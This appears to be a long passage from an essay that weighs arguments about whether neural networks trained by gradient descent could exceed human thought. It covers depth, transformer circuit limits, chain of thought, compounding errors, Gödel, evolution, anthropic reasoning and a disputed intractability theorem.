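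Cybenko wrote that he had dealt only with whether an approximating network exists, and that he suspected most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". He proved existence by assuming that networks cannot approximate some continuous function and deriving a contradiction, without constructing a network. Hornik and colleagues concluded that when a network fails in practice, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few units, or a target that the inputs do not fully determine. Nearly every objection that a sceptic might raise is compatible with that conclusion.

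Cybenko's suspicion was about most functions, and the useful ones may be unusual. In *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, Barron (1993) found a large class of functions that avoid the explosion in the number of units. Roughly, these functions don't have too much rapid oscillation, which he measured by breaking each function into waves. Their average squared error falls in proportion to 1/N for a network with N units. Making the typical error ten times smaller therefore takes 100 times as many units, whether there are two inputs or a thousand. For the same improvement with ten inputs, the staircase method would need ten billion times as many cells. But Barron's bound also includes a constant that depends on the function, and nobody has calculated it for anything like writing a good legal brief.

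### Why depth can save units

All these results concern a single layer. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, showed with an elementary example how much a network can gain from more layers. Write r for the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Three units in two layers can compute

tent(x) = r(2r(x) − 4r(x − ½))

This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½, and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Suppose its output is fed into a second copy. As x goes from 0 to ½, the first output goes from 0 to 1, so the second output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. As x goes from ½ to 1, the first output returns from 1 to 0, so the second output rises and falls again. The graph of the second output therefore has two peaks. A third copy makes four, and each further copy doubles the number. Twenty copies, which use 60 units in 40 layers, make 524,288 peaks.

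Stacking layers multiplies the number of bends in the graph, but placing units side by side in a single layer only adds to it. With one input, each unit can bend the graph in only one place, so a single-layer network needs more than a million units to draw those peaks exactly. Even a rough approximation takes many units. Telgarsky took 1,048,576 evenly spaced points and labelled them alternately 0 and 1. The deep network classifies them all correctly, while any single-layer network with 65,536 units or fewer gets at least a sixth of them wrong.

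Telgarsky chose the zigzag because it is hard for shallow networks, and he acknowledges that his result covers only a narrow family of functions. Mukherjee and Talukdar suggest that vision and language also reward depth because they have a hierarchical structure, but this is an intuition, not a theorem. Still, a lot of reasoning clearly involves composition. In long division or a proof, each step works on the result of the one before. Telgarsky also found that the network doesn't need different weights at each stage. One block of three units, applied to its own output twenty times, computes the same zigzag. A language model does something similar when it applies the same weights to produce each new token.

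### Ten layers for a tenth of a second

None of this indicates how large a network would have to be to do what people do. In a 2014 talk, Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, estimated the number of layers needed from the firing rate of biological neurons. Neurons fire no more than about 100 times a second, which allows about ten firings in succession in a tenth of a second. Anything a person can do that quickly, such as recognising a face, therefore takes about ten sequential steps, with a vast number of neurons working in parallel at each step. If artificial neurons are similar enough to biological ones, a large network with ten layers could do it too.

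The argument has an advantage over the approximation theorems because it starts from a real network of limited size, the human brain. Some of its premises are stronger than others.

The figure of ten steps is rough. Some neurons fire several hundred times a second, and the computer scientist Jerome Feldman, who made a similar argument in the 1980s, allowed up to 100 steps for actions lasting a few tenths of a second. A neuron also computes more than a single artificial unit does. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London needed a network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. Ten steps of eight layers each make 80 layers. Llama 3.1 already has 126, so this correction does not change the conclusion.

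A bigger uncertainty is how large the network would need to be. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion connections between them. A network with one weight per connection would have about 250 times as many weights as Llama, and it would need more if the internal workings of each neuron matter. But it might need fewer, because a brain uses only some of its neurons for any one glance, and much of the biological detail may not matter for thought. Nobody knows which of these corrections is larger.

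The brain's response also depends on its state when the tenth of a second begins. A doctor who glances at a scan, for example, already knows what the patient said a minute ago. A network can match the doctor only if its input includes the same information, which a long prompt can supply.

The most serious gap in the argument is that people do their best thinking over hours or years. By Sutskever's count, an hour of thought takes 360,000 sequential steps. Unless there is some shortcut, a ten-layer network cannot carry out a calculation that long in a single run. It would have to run many times and keep its intermediate results.

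To show that a network can exceed the human level, the argument also needs the assumption that the brain is not the best possible network. This is plausible, since a brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and its fastest signals travel at little more than 100 metres a second. It would be surprising if these constraints did not limit human thought, and a data centre has none of them.

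### What one pass of a transformer cannot do

Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, process a text in a fixed number of sequential steps, called layers. A transformer holds a list of numbers for each token in the text, and each layer updates all the lists at the same time, combining information from different tokens. A longer text therefore adds parallel work but no extra layers.

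Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, worked out what this rules out by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit here is a network of simple logic gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve under three conditions:

- The gates are AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates, which output 1 when at least some set number of their inputs are 1.
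- The number of gates grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the input.
- The depth does not grow at all.

Merrill and Sabharwal assumed that the numbers inside the transformer have enough precision to record a position in the text, but not enough to store the whole text in one number. They proved that, under this assumption, a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. Roughly, this is because threshold circuits can do the arithmetic of one layer in constant depth, so a fixed number of layers also needs only constant depth.

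Tracking swaps is the standard example of a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. Suppose five cups stand in a row with a coin under the first, and someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. The coin moves to position 3, then to 5, and stays there. A person can follow any number of swaps by keeping one finger on the right cup, but takes them one at a time. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) point out in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that the same structure occurs in following chess moves written as pairs of squares, in working out the value of a variable in a program, and in a story where people keep trading coins. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) extends the result to video of identical objects changing places.

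Some tracking is easy because the order of events doesn't matter. To know whether a light is on after a thousand presses of the switch, it is enough to count the presses, and threshold gates are good at counting. When cups are rearranged, the order of the moves does matter, and with five or more cups no chain of counting-like steps is enough to track them. Tracking five cups belongs to a family of problems called NC¹, whose circuits may grow deeper as the input grows longer, but only in proportion to the logarithm of its length. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), any other problem in this family can be converted into one about rearranging five objects.

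The limit depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different, which complexity theorists widely believe. But Merrill and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰. The limit also concerns exact answers on inputs of unlimited length. A shortcut works for lists of a practical length. It combines each pair of neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement, then combines neighbouring rearrangements in the same way until only one is left. A thousand swaps take ten rounds. If a transformer spent two layers on each round, 126 layers would be enough for about nine quintillion swaps.

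So real models could in principle have weights that track very long lists in a single pass, but the experiments by Merrill and colleagues suggest that training doesn't readily produce such weights. Transformers with a fixed number of layers failed to learn the task as the sequences grew, while a simple recurrent network, which updates a running state after every item, learned it with one layer.

Recurrent networks fell out of favour for large language models partly because their step-by-step updates make them slow to train. In their earlier paper, Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any network as easy to run in parallel as a transformer will have similar limits. If so, the property that makes training on trillions of tokens practical may also keep a single pass shallow. Merrill and colleagues found the same limit in state-space models, an alternative to transformers, but removed it with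 a small change that still allowed parallel training.

### How chain of thought adds depth

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof excludes models that read their own output, which include every chatbot. A model with a chain of thought can write down the coin's position after each swap, so a shallow network can compute each new position from the last one written and the next swap. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves the general result that, with T written steps, a transformer of constant depth can imitate any circuit of T gates, however deep the circuit is.

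Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the results and treat the number of written steps as a resource, like time or memory. How much a transformer gains depends on how fast this number may grow with the length of the input:

- **Logarithmically:** very little. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the transformer stays within a class fairly close to TC⁰.
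- **In proportion to the length:** enough for anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one reading. This includes the five cups, which have only 120 possible arrangements.
- **As any polynomial:** exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, according to *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023).

Generating a chain of tokens largely answers the worry about shallow networks. In a 126-layer model, a chain of 3,000 tokens passes through 378,000 layers in sequence, slightly more than Sutskever's count for an hour of human thought. This comparison makes the model look better than it is in one respect. Only the chosen token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom, and a token from Llama's vocabulary holds just 17 bits, far less than a brain carries over from one moment to the next. Practical models also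 have a limited context window (Kolaitis and Sengupta give the example of 256,000 tokens), so a long enough calculation eventually needs outside storage.

If some program of reasonable length and speed produces superhuman thought, a transformer that writes out its steps can run it. The approximation theorems do not establish whether such a program exists, and a transformer's ability to run one does not imply that training will find it.

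### Do errors compound?

Writing out thousands of steps creates a new problem if each one can go wrong. Yann LeCun has argued since 2023 that this dooms models that produce text one token at a time. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct at the end is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at one per cent and *n* at 1,000,

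0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about one chance in 23,000. Making the model better only postpones the collapse. With *e* at a tenth of a per cent, the chance of success is 37 per cent after 1,000 tokens but has fallen to one in 22,000 after 10,000. LeCun concluded that nothing short of a major redesign would fix this.

The arithmetic is right, but the formula depends on two assumptions that ordinary text does not satisfy. One is that every token has the same independent chance of being wrong. In a typical answer, most tokens are nearly certain given the earlier ones, such as the second half of a name or the closing bracket in a line of code. If only 20 of the 1,000 tokens are uncertain, and each is 99 per cent reliable, the answer is right 82 per cent of the time.

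The other assumption is that errors are never corrected, whereas a person who notices a mistake in a calculation can fix it. Suppose that a chain of thought goes wrong at one per cent of its steps, as before, but that whenever it is wrong, each further step has a 50 per cent chance of correcting it. In the long run, it will be on course about 98 per cent of the time, whether it has 1,000 steps or a million. If the chance of correction is only ten per cent, the figure is still 91 per cent. Engineers have long relied on this principle. In 1956, John von Neumann showed how to build reliable computing machines from unreliable parts by adding redundancy.

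Recent work fits this picture better than LeCun's formula. The achievements of 2026 that Genewein and colleagues list include the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in less than two weeks. If each line had a 99 per cent chance of being correct and no mistake could be repaired, the chance of success would have been less than 1 in 10^2,000. But compilers and tests catch many mistakes in programs, so the example is more relevant to the loose reading, in which other software surrounds the network, than to a network left to check itself.

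The lack of independence between errors can also hurt a model. If it misreads a question, it may make the same mistake every time it checks its answer, and then neither repetition nor a vote among many copies will help. LeCun's objection therefore comes down to how often a model detects its own errors, which will differ between fields. The objection gives no reason to think that a network that corrects itself well enough is impossible.

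### Gödel and the mathematician

The objections so far assume that a computer could in principle reproduce thought. Roger Penrose denies this, based on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Gödel showed that for any set of axioms and rules, F, that covers basic arithmetic and that a computer could apply mechanically, one can construct a statement G that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". If F is consistent, G is true and F cannot prove it.

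Suppose that some algorithm F captures everything a mathematician can know by mathematical insight, and that the mathematician knows F is sound, meaning it proves only truths. The mathematician can then conclude that F is consistent, and therefore that its Gödel sentence G is true. But F cannot prove G, so it does not capture everything the mathematician can know. The same reasoning applies to any replacement for F. Penrose infers that mathematical understanding involves a physical process that no computer can simulate, and he has looked for one in quantum effects inside brain cells. Guerzhoy points out that if Penrose is right, thought may still be a computation in some wider sense, but one that no standard computer can perform.

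Penrose's argument is better than its reputation, because it requires only that mathematicians could recognise the soundness of their own best methods, not that they never make mistakes. Most logicians think this requirement is where it fails. Gödel's proof shows that if a formal system F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence G is true, but F can normally prove that as well. To assert G outright, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and nobody could know this for an algorithm as complicated as a whole human mind. Gottlob Frege thought the axioms of his own logic were plainly true until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902. Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion than Penrose, that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems no human could ever solve.

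Gödel's theorem also does not apply directly to a neural network that guesses, makes mistakes and revises them, because such a network is not a consistent formal system. Premise 2 requires only better performance, so it could hold even if Penrose is right about understanding. Working mathematicians nearly always prove theorems from standard axioms, which a computer can apply. AI systems have begun to produce such proofs in a form that a computer can check. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, many of them in this form, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the speed of quantum computers. AI systems produced these results without any uncomputable ingredient that human insight may have.

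### Complex systems

In their 2023 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue from the nature of the brain that nobody can build a machine with human-level intelligence. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) sets out their argument in steps. The brain is a complex system. The only way to engineer such a machine is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, so nobody can build the machine.

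The step about prediction has a serious basis, because the behaviour of a complex system depends on its long history as well as its present condition, and averaging over past behaviour loses information that matters. In a conversation, for example, one unexpected remark can change what every later sentence means. Landgrebe and Smith hold that no known mathematics can predict such a process well enough for engineering.

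Rapaport replies that a limit on known methods does not prove impossibility, and that one of the books on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite describes such systems as algorithmic. More importantly, he argues that AI has to perform a function, which does not require emulation, and that there are many ways to perform it at a human level. People do not predict each other exactly either. A self-driving car needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but it does not need a mathematical guarantee that it will have none.

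The second reply seems decisive for premise 2. A program can beat a chess champion without predicting the champion's moves, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov without being anything like a model of his brain. A machine could likewise give someone better advice than any human adviser would, even though Landgrebe and Smith may well be right that no one will ever forecast what a particular person will say on a given day.

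### Whether thought is computation at all

The last objection is that the question confuses simulating thought with thinking. The philosopher John Searle gave this objection its best-known form in 1980. He imagined himself in a room with a rule book for answering questions in Chinese, a language he did not know. He could give perfect answers by matching the shapes of the characters to the rules, without understanding a word. He argued that a computer is in the same position, because a program is defined by how it manipulates symbols, and nothing in it gives them meaning. On this view, a computer that simulates thought is not thinking, just as a simulated storm does not make anyone wet.

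Guerzhoy found that objections of this kind are hard to translate into the terms of computer science, as one would expect if the objections are right. But the comparison with a storm works only for some things. A simulated storm does not wet the ground, whereas a simulated calculation gives the actual sum, and a game of chess against a simulated opponent is a real game of chess. The products of thought that matter for premise 2, such as proofs, designs and plans, are like the sum, because a simulation of thought can produce real ones. Searle grants this in his own example, where the answers that come out of the room are perfect.

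A computer can also predict what something does even if that thing is not a computer, as when astronomers calculate a planet's orbit accurately enough to land a probe on it. If the brain's responses follow from physical processes that a computer can approximate, a computer can produce similar responses, whether or not the brain is itself a computer. This argument does not answer Penrose, who denies that the physics is computable. Searle accepted that a computer might simulate the brain. His objection is about whether such a machine would understand anything, and it does not limit how good the machine's answers could be.

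## Whether any learner could find it: evolution and a claimed proof of intractability

Even if premise 2 is true, and some network that people could build thinks better than they do, a learning method still has to find its weights. In premise 3 that method is gradient descent, but two general arguments concern whether any method could do it, and they reach opposite conclusions. One is that natural selection produced human intelligence without aiming at it, so engineers who do aim at it should manage too. The other is that no feasible method can learn human-like behaviour from data, which a 2024 theorem is claimed to prove.

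### The argument from evolution

In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight. Long before anyone built an aeroplane, birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things could fly, and brains similarly show that matter can think. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out in premises, which Shulman and Bostrom quote in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). The first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles. The second is that if evolution can do that, we can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long. Chalmers concludes that we probably can produce it before long.

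Nearly everything depends on the "if" premise, which Shulman and Bostrom break into three claims:

- If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is "non-hard" for evolution, meaning that it doesn't take extraordinary luck.
- If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
- If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

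In another version of the argument, engineers rerun evolution by breeding and selecting programs on fast computers. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that this will work, because they estimate that matching evolution's computation would take more than another century of Moore's law. But their estimate doesn't apply to the version above, which doesn't specify a method, or to gradient descent, which doesn't involve breeding programs.

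There are good reasons to think that engineers have an easier job than evolution did. Evolution was not directed at intelligence. A cleverer animal may need more food or take longer to grow up, and where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as parasites' ability to infect hosts and hosts' ability to resist them. Mutations that have always been lethal also keep recurring. An engineer can select for intelligence alone, make the tests gradually harder, and use a computer that runs on electricity instead of having to evolve cells first.

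Gradient descent also has the advantage of calculating which direction lowers the loss fastest. In a network with a million weights, a small random change typically alters the loss about a thousandth as much as a change of the same size in that direction, and half of all random changes increase the loss. The ratio of the two effects is the square root of the number of weights, so for Llama 3.1 it is about 640,000. But evolution could change anything about an organism, including how it learns, while gradient descent adjusts only the weights in a design that somebody has already chosen.

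None of this proves that engineers will succeed. Shulman and Bostrom point out that confidence in engineers needs a basis other than evolution. Someone with enough of that confidence wouldn't need the evolutionary argument, since brilliant engineers could solve even problems that evolution could not.

### Would we know if evolution had been lucky?

Evolution produced human intelligence, but our existence seems to be no evidence of whether that was hard. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In both cases, everyone who can ask the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved.

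Whether that is right depends on how one should reason from one's own existence, which is an unsettled problem. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You wake up and find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

On the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers of your kind. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is. Your room number makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101. Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence itself also favours possibilities with more observers. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you look at the number. Once you look,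 the two effects cancel and the odds are even.

The choice makes an enormous difference for the evolution of intelligence. With the self-sampling assumption alone, and evolved intelligent beings as the relevant kind of observer, the fact that we evolved favours neither the smooth path nor the rare accident. Adding self-indication multiplies the odds of the smooth path over the rare accident by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because the smooth path produces that many times more observers like us. Someone who reasoned this way would bet heavily against the rare accident even if the biological evidence favoured it by a trillion trillion to one.

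That is a suspicious amount of confidence to get from reasoning alone. The self-indication assumption also implies that if there is any chance of a universe with infinitely many people like us, we should be certain that we live in one. Some philosophers accept this, but an argument about machine intelligence is stronger if it doesn't depend on the assumption, so the details of natural history matter.

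### Octopuses, crows and the time left on the clock

Selection effects guarantee that we will find intelligence among our own ancestors, but not that we will find it elsewhere. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have large nervous systems, good memories and some use of tools. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools in the wild, and a captive crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to get food. Elephants are another example of intelligence outside our own ancestry. The step from a very simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal therefore can't have required extraordinary luck, at least on a planet like ours.

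Shulman and Bostrom add several qualifications. Octopus intelligence may work in a way that cannot scale up to ours, much as chess programs did not become general reasoners. The wormlike ancestor already had nerve cells and perhaps some obscure feature that made later brains possible. Either may have been a fluke. The fact that no other species reached the human level is weaker evidence that this level is hard to evolve than it looks, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Humans have driven many large animals to extinction, and no other hominid survives.

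The physicist Brandon Carter used the age of the Earth to argue that intelligence is rare. It took more than four billion years to appear here, and the Sun will make the planet uninhabitable in roughly another billion. Nothing in biology links the time that intelligence typically takes to the lifetime of a star, so it would be a coincidence if the two were similar. If intelligence typically took much less time, we would probably have appeared earlier. Carter concluded that it typically takes much longer than planets stay habitable, and that we are an exception.

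The same dates, however, limit how many lucky breaks there can have been. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error. Some locks take ten or a hundred hours on average, so nearly everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, each hard lock takes about the same time, however hard it is, and about that much time is left at the end. The more hard locks there are, the less time is left.

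If the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years in total and intelligence took 4.4 billion years to evolve, it took 80 per cent of the available time. Among similar planets where intelligence evolves, the share where it evolves this early is 0.8ⁿ, where *n* is the number of hard steps. This share is 51 per cent for three steps, 21 per cent for seven, and about 1 per cent for twenty. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and probably no more than one in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

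But even a few hard steps could have required enormous luck. Among people who opened every lock in time, the time spent on a lock that takes a million years on average would look just like the time spent on a ten-hour lock. The evolution of intelligence could therefore have depended on a single astronomically unlikely event, although engineers needn't repeat that event if it was the origin of life or of complex cells. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary argument survives, with strong support if one accepts the self-indication assumption and perhaps moderate support if one doesn't. Moderate support seems about right, mainly because of the evidence from octopuses and crows.

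### Evolution searched for learners

A different objection to applying the argument to neural networks is that evolution found a recipe for growing a brain that learns, not the contents of an educated mind. Each person then spends decades learning. The human genome has about three billion letters, which can hold six billion bits, or one bit for every 17,000 connections in the brain, so it cannot list the strengths of those connections. Shulman and Bostrom touch on this when they note that a computer rerun of evolution would plausibly have to simulate each candidate's brain development and learning before scoring it.

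At an AI company, researchers choose the network's design, the training method and the data, largely by trial and error, and gradient descent then sets the weights. On one natural comparison, the researchers' work corresponds to evolution, and gradient descent corresponds to what a person learns in childhood. Evolution's success would then show that trial and error can find *some* system that learns well, but not that a transformer trained by gradient descent is such a system.

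Another comparison is possible. If a trained language model counts as a learner because it picks up tasks from its prompt, then training does part of what evolution did as well as part of what childhood does. We can't tell from the history of life which comparison is better.

Evolution's example also supports the argument only up to the human level. There is some reason to think higher levels are possible, since the first species able to build a civilisation would probably do so soon after it became clever enough, well before it became as clever as possible. This is a guess about where humans stand, and the evidence from octopuses doesn't help to test it.

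### A theorem about learning to be human

If evolution shows that the search is feasible, a proof that it is infeasible must contain a mistake or be about something else. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer such a proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation and that a program for it exists in principle. But they argue that existence in principle means little, and quote Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

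They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour and has every advantage. The examples contain no errors and cost nothing, and Dr Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call *AI-by-Learning*, has these ingredients:

- *s* is a situation, written as a string of *n* bits, so that *n* measures how complex situations can be.
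- *b* is a behaviour, also a string of bits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of those that a person might show in situation *s*.
- 𝒟 is the probability distribution from which Dr Ingenia draws pairs of a situation and a behaviour.
- *A* is the algorithm that Dr Ingenia is looking for, and *K* is the maximum length of the program that describes it.

Given *K* and a way to draw samples from 𝒟, the task is to find a program no longer than *K* whose algorithm *A*, with probability at least δ(*n*), satisfies

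Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten of them are human-like, a guess is right 1 per cent of the time. The algorithm has to beat that rate by ε(*n*), and Dr Ingenia's method has to produce such an algorithm in only a fraction δ(*n*) of attempts. Both quantities can be tiny, as long as they don't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. With *n* at 1,000 and ε at 1/*n*, an algorithm that is right 1.1 per cent of the time meets the requirement.

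Van Rooij and colleagues set this very low bar on purpose, because if even meeting it is infeasible, then achieving real human likeness must be too. Their theorem is that the task is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in time that grows only as a polynomial in *n*. The time needed therefore becomes astronomical as situations become more complex.

### How the proof works

The proof links AI-by-Learning to an artificial problem called *Perfect-vs-Chance*, which has no connection to human thought. Someone supplies samples (*x*, *y*) from a distribution, where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit, along with a number *k* and a promise that one of two things is true:

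- **Perfect:** some efficient program of size at most *k* always predicts *y* from *x*.
- **Chance:** no program of size at most *k* predicts *y* with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the δ(*n*) above).

The task is to determine which case holds. The extra term in the second case is negligible. When *n* = 10,000 and δ = 1/2, it is 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰.

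A cipher shows why it can be hard to tell perfectly predictable data from coin flips. Suppose that *y* is one bit of the output of a good cipher with *x* as the input. A short program that contains the key predicts *y* every time. To anyone without the key, the samples look like coin flips, and telling the difference would amount to breaking the cipher. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable in general, under standard assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly.

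Now suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast method *M* for AI-by-Learning. It could be used on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour. There are only two behaviours, so guessing is right half the time. Set *K* equal to *k*.
2. Run *M* many times on samples from the distribution, to get many candidate algorithms.
3. Test each candidate on fresh samples and keep the best.
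4. If the best candidate clearly beats guessing, answer "perfect". If not, answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, each run of *M* has a reasonable probability of finding a program that does better than guessing, so many runs are unlikely to all fail. Even if only one run in a hundred succeeds, 500 runs all fail less than 1 per cent of the time. If no good program exists, no candidate can pass the test. Every step is fast, so *M* would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Hirahara proved that no method can do this, so *M* cannot exist.

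Van Rooij and colleagues argue that any AI system people build in the near future must be a "decoy" that fails to capture human behaviour even approximately and goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They attribute apparent success to weak testing, and cite cases in which a system's human likeness disappeared under stricter tests. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because if engineers could make and join the pieces quickly, they would have a fast method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

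### Whose behaviour is it?

The difficulty is in the first step, as *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) explains. This reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, 𝒟 is the distribution of human behaviour. But in the proof, they run *M* on the distribution from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can be almost anything, including the output of a cipher. A method that learns human behaviour need not work on ciphers. If it fails there, step 4 gives the wrong answer, and the contradiction never arises.

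The proof does work if *M* has to succeed on every distribution, and Guerzhoy notes that the paper's appendix requires this. But then the proof shows that no fast method can learn every function that a short program computes. Computer scientists have known about such limits since the 1980s, and the limits have no special connection to people.

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. If the situations are photographs, neighbouring points tend to have similar colours, and edges join up into objects. If the behaviours are chess moves, the rules exclude most of them. A learner biased towards such structure can exploit it.

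Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out something computers have already learned to do. The argument's mathematics is not specific to minds, so one could replace human-like AI with recognising the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and conclude that no computer can feasibly learn to do it. A neural network trained by gradient descent did it in 2012. Its top choice among 1,000 categories was right more than half the time, whereas random guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time.

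The theorem's low standard creates the same problem for language. Text is a record of human behaviour, in which the situation is everything written so far and the behaviour is the next word. Language models predict that word far better than chance, or they would produce gibberish. They may still differ from people in important ways, but van Rooij and colleagues' theorem concerns doing slightly better than chance. The paper states explicitly that existing systems fail to meet even this standard, and for written text that claim is plainly false.

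A defender could claim instead that systems succeed only while situations are simple, and that the computation required will explode later. The theorem can't be used to predict when, since intractability describes how the computation required grows as *n* increases without limit. Complexity theory can still matter in practice, because modern encryption depends on problems that are hard at practical sizes. A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, therefore goes too far when it infers that the theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. But cryptographers choose those problems carefully for their difficulty, and nobody chose human behaviour to be hard to learn. If anything, the opposite is true, since children have to be able to learn most of what people do.

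Children learn with a brain that evolution has prepared for the task. A learner's built-in preferences are called its inductive bias, and a learner whose bias suits the problem can do very well. Convolutional networks, for example, work well on photographs because they look for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture. Guerzhoy argues that a proof that human-like AI is intractable would have to show that no suitable bias for human behaviour is available. He accepts that researchers might never find such a bias, and that he has not proved that machines can learn to behave like people. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown human-level AI to be inevitable.

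### Could someone repair the proof?

Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. The most promising alternative is to find a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues provide some material for this when they stress that people can handle an unlimited range of situations and, with pen and paper, carry out any computation. If so, human behaviour includes working through ciphers and other calculations whose rules are infeasible to recover from the results.

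Guerzhoy has two replies. The first is that people do long calculations on paper, and learning may become much easier if the training data include the intermediate steps. The second is that the procedures people follow may all be known ones, or close to them. If the data also include a program for each procedure, the learner has little left to discover.

He grants that some human behaviour is unlearnable. No machine can learn to predict a message encrypted with a secret random key as long as the message. No person can predict it either, so the failure would not show that the machine is less intelligent than people. A good model of such messages would treat the symbols as random. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow suggests that machine learning in general relies partly on this use of probability, which lets a model cope with data from processes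 more complex than anything it could compute.

Even a repaired theorem would be only partly relevant to superhuman intelligence. AI-by-Learning requires a machine to do what people would do. If a Go program finds a winning move no human would consider, that move does not count as success, yet the program satisfies the narrow reading of "surpassing human intelligence". Even if imitating people proved infeasible, training on measured results might still work.

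Van Rooij and Guest have since restated their conclusion that AI cannot realistically scale up to human cognition in the foreseeable future, and they still cite the 2024 theorem for it. In an account from Radboud University, they also argue that it is a mistake to treat AI models as explanations of the mind. They compare the models to tide tables, which people used long before anyone understood what caused the tides.

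This seems right, and it doesn't depend on the theorem. It is even in tension with the theorem, because tide tables predict the tides very well. If AI models are like tide tables, they can match what people do without explaining it. That may be a serious problem for cognitive science, which the 2024 paper set out to defend, but premise 3 requires only performance.

### A lucky Earth, or P = NP

Guerzhoy has another argument that returns to evolution, aimed at people who believe both that everything about us is physical and that producing beings with human-level language is computationally intractable. Intractability claims of this kind normally depend on the assumption that P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists think NP is larger, but nobody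 has proved it.

The Earth is a physical system, and it produced beings with human-level language. If doing so is intractable, Guerzhoy argues, then either P = NP and the problem only seemed intractable, or something exponentially unlikely happened here, perhaps hidden from us by a selection effect. He clearly prefers the first option, because doubting P ≠ NP is unusual but respectable, while believing in an exponentially unlikely event is much worse. Anyone who finds both options unattractive can instead reject the premise and conclude that producing language users was never intractable.

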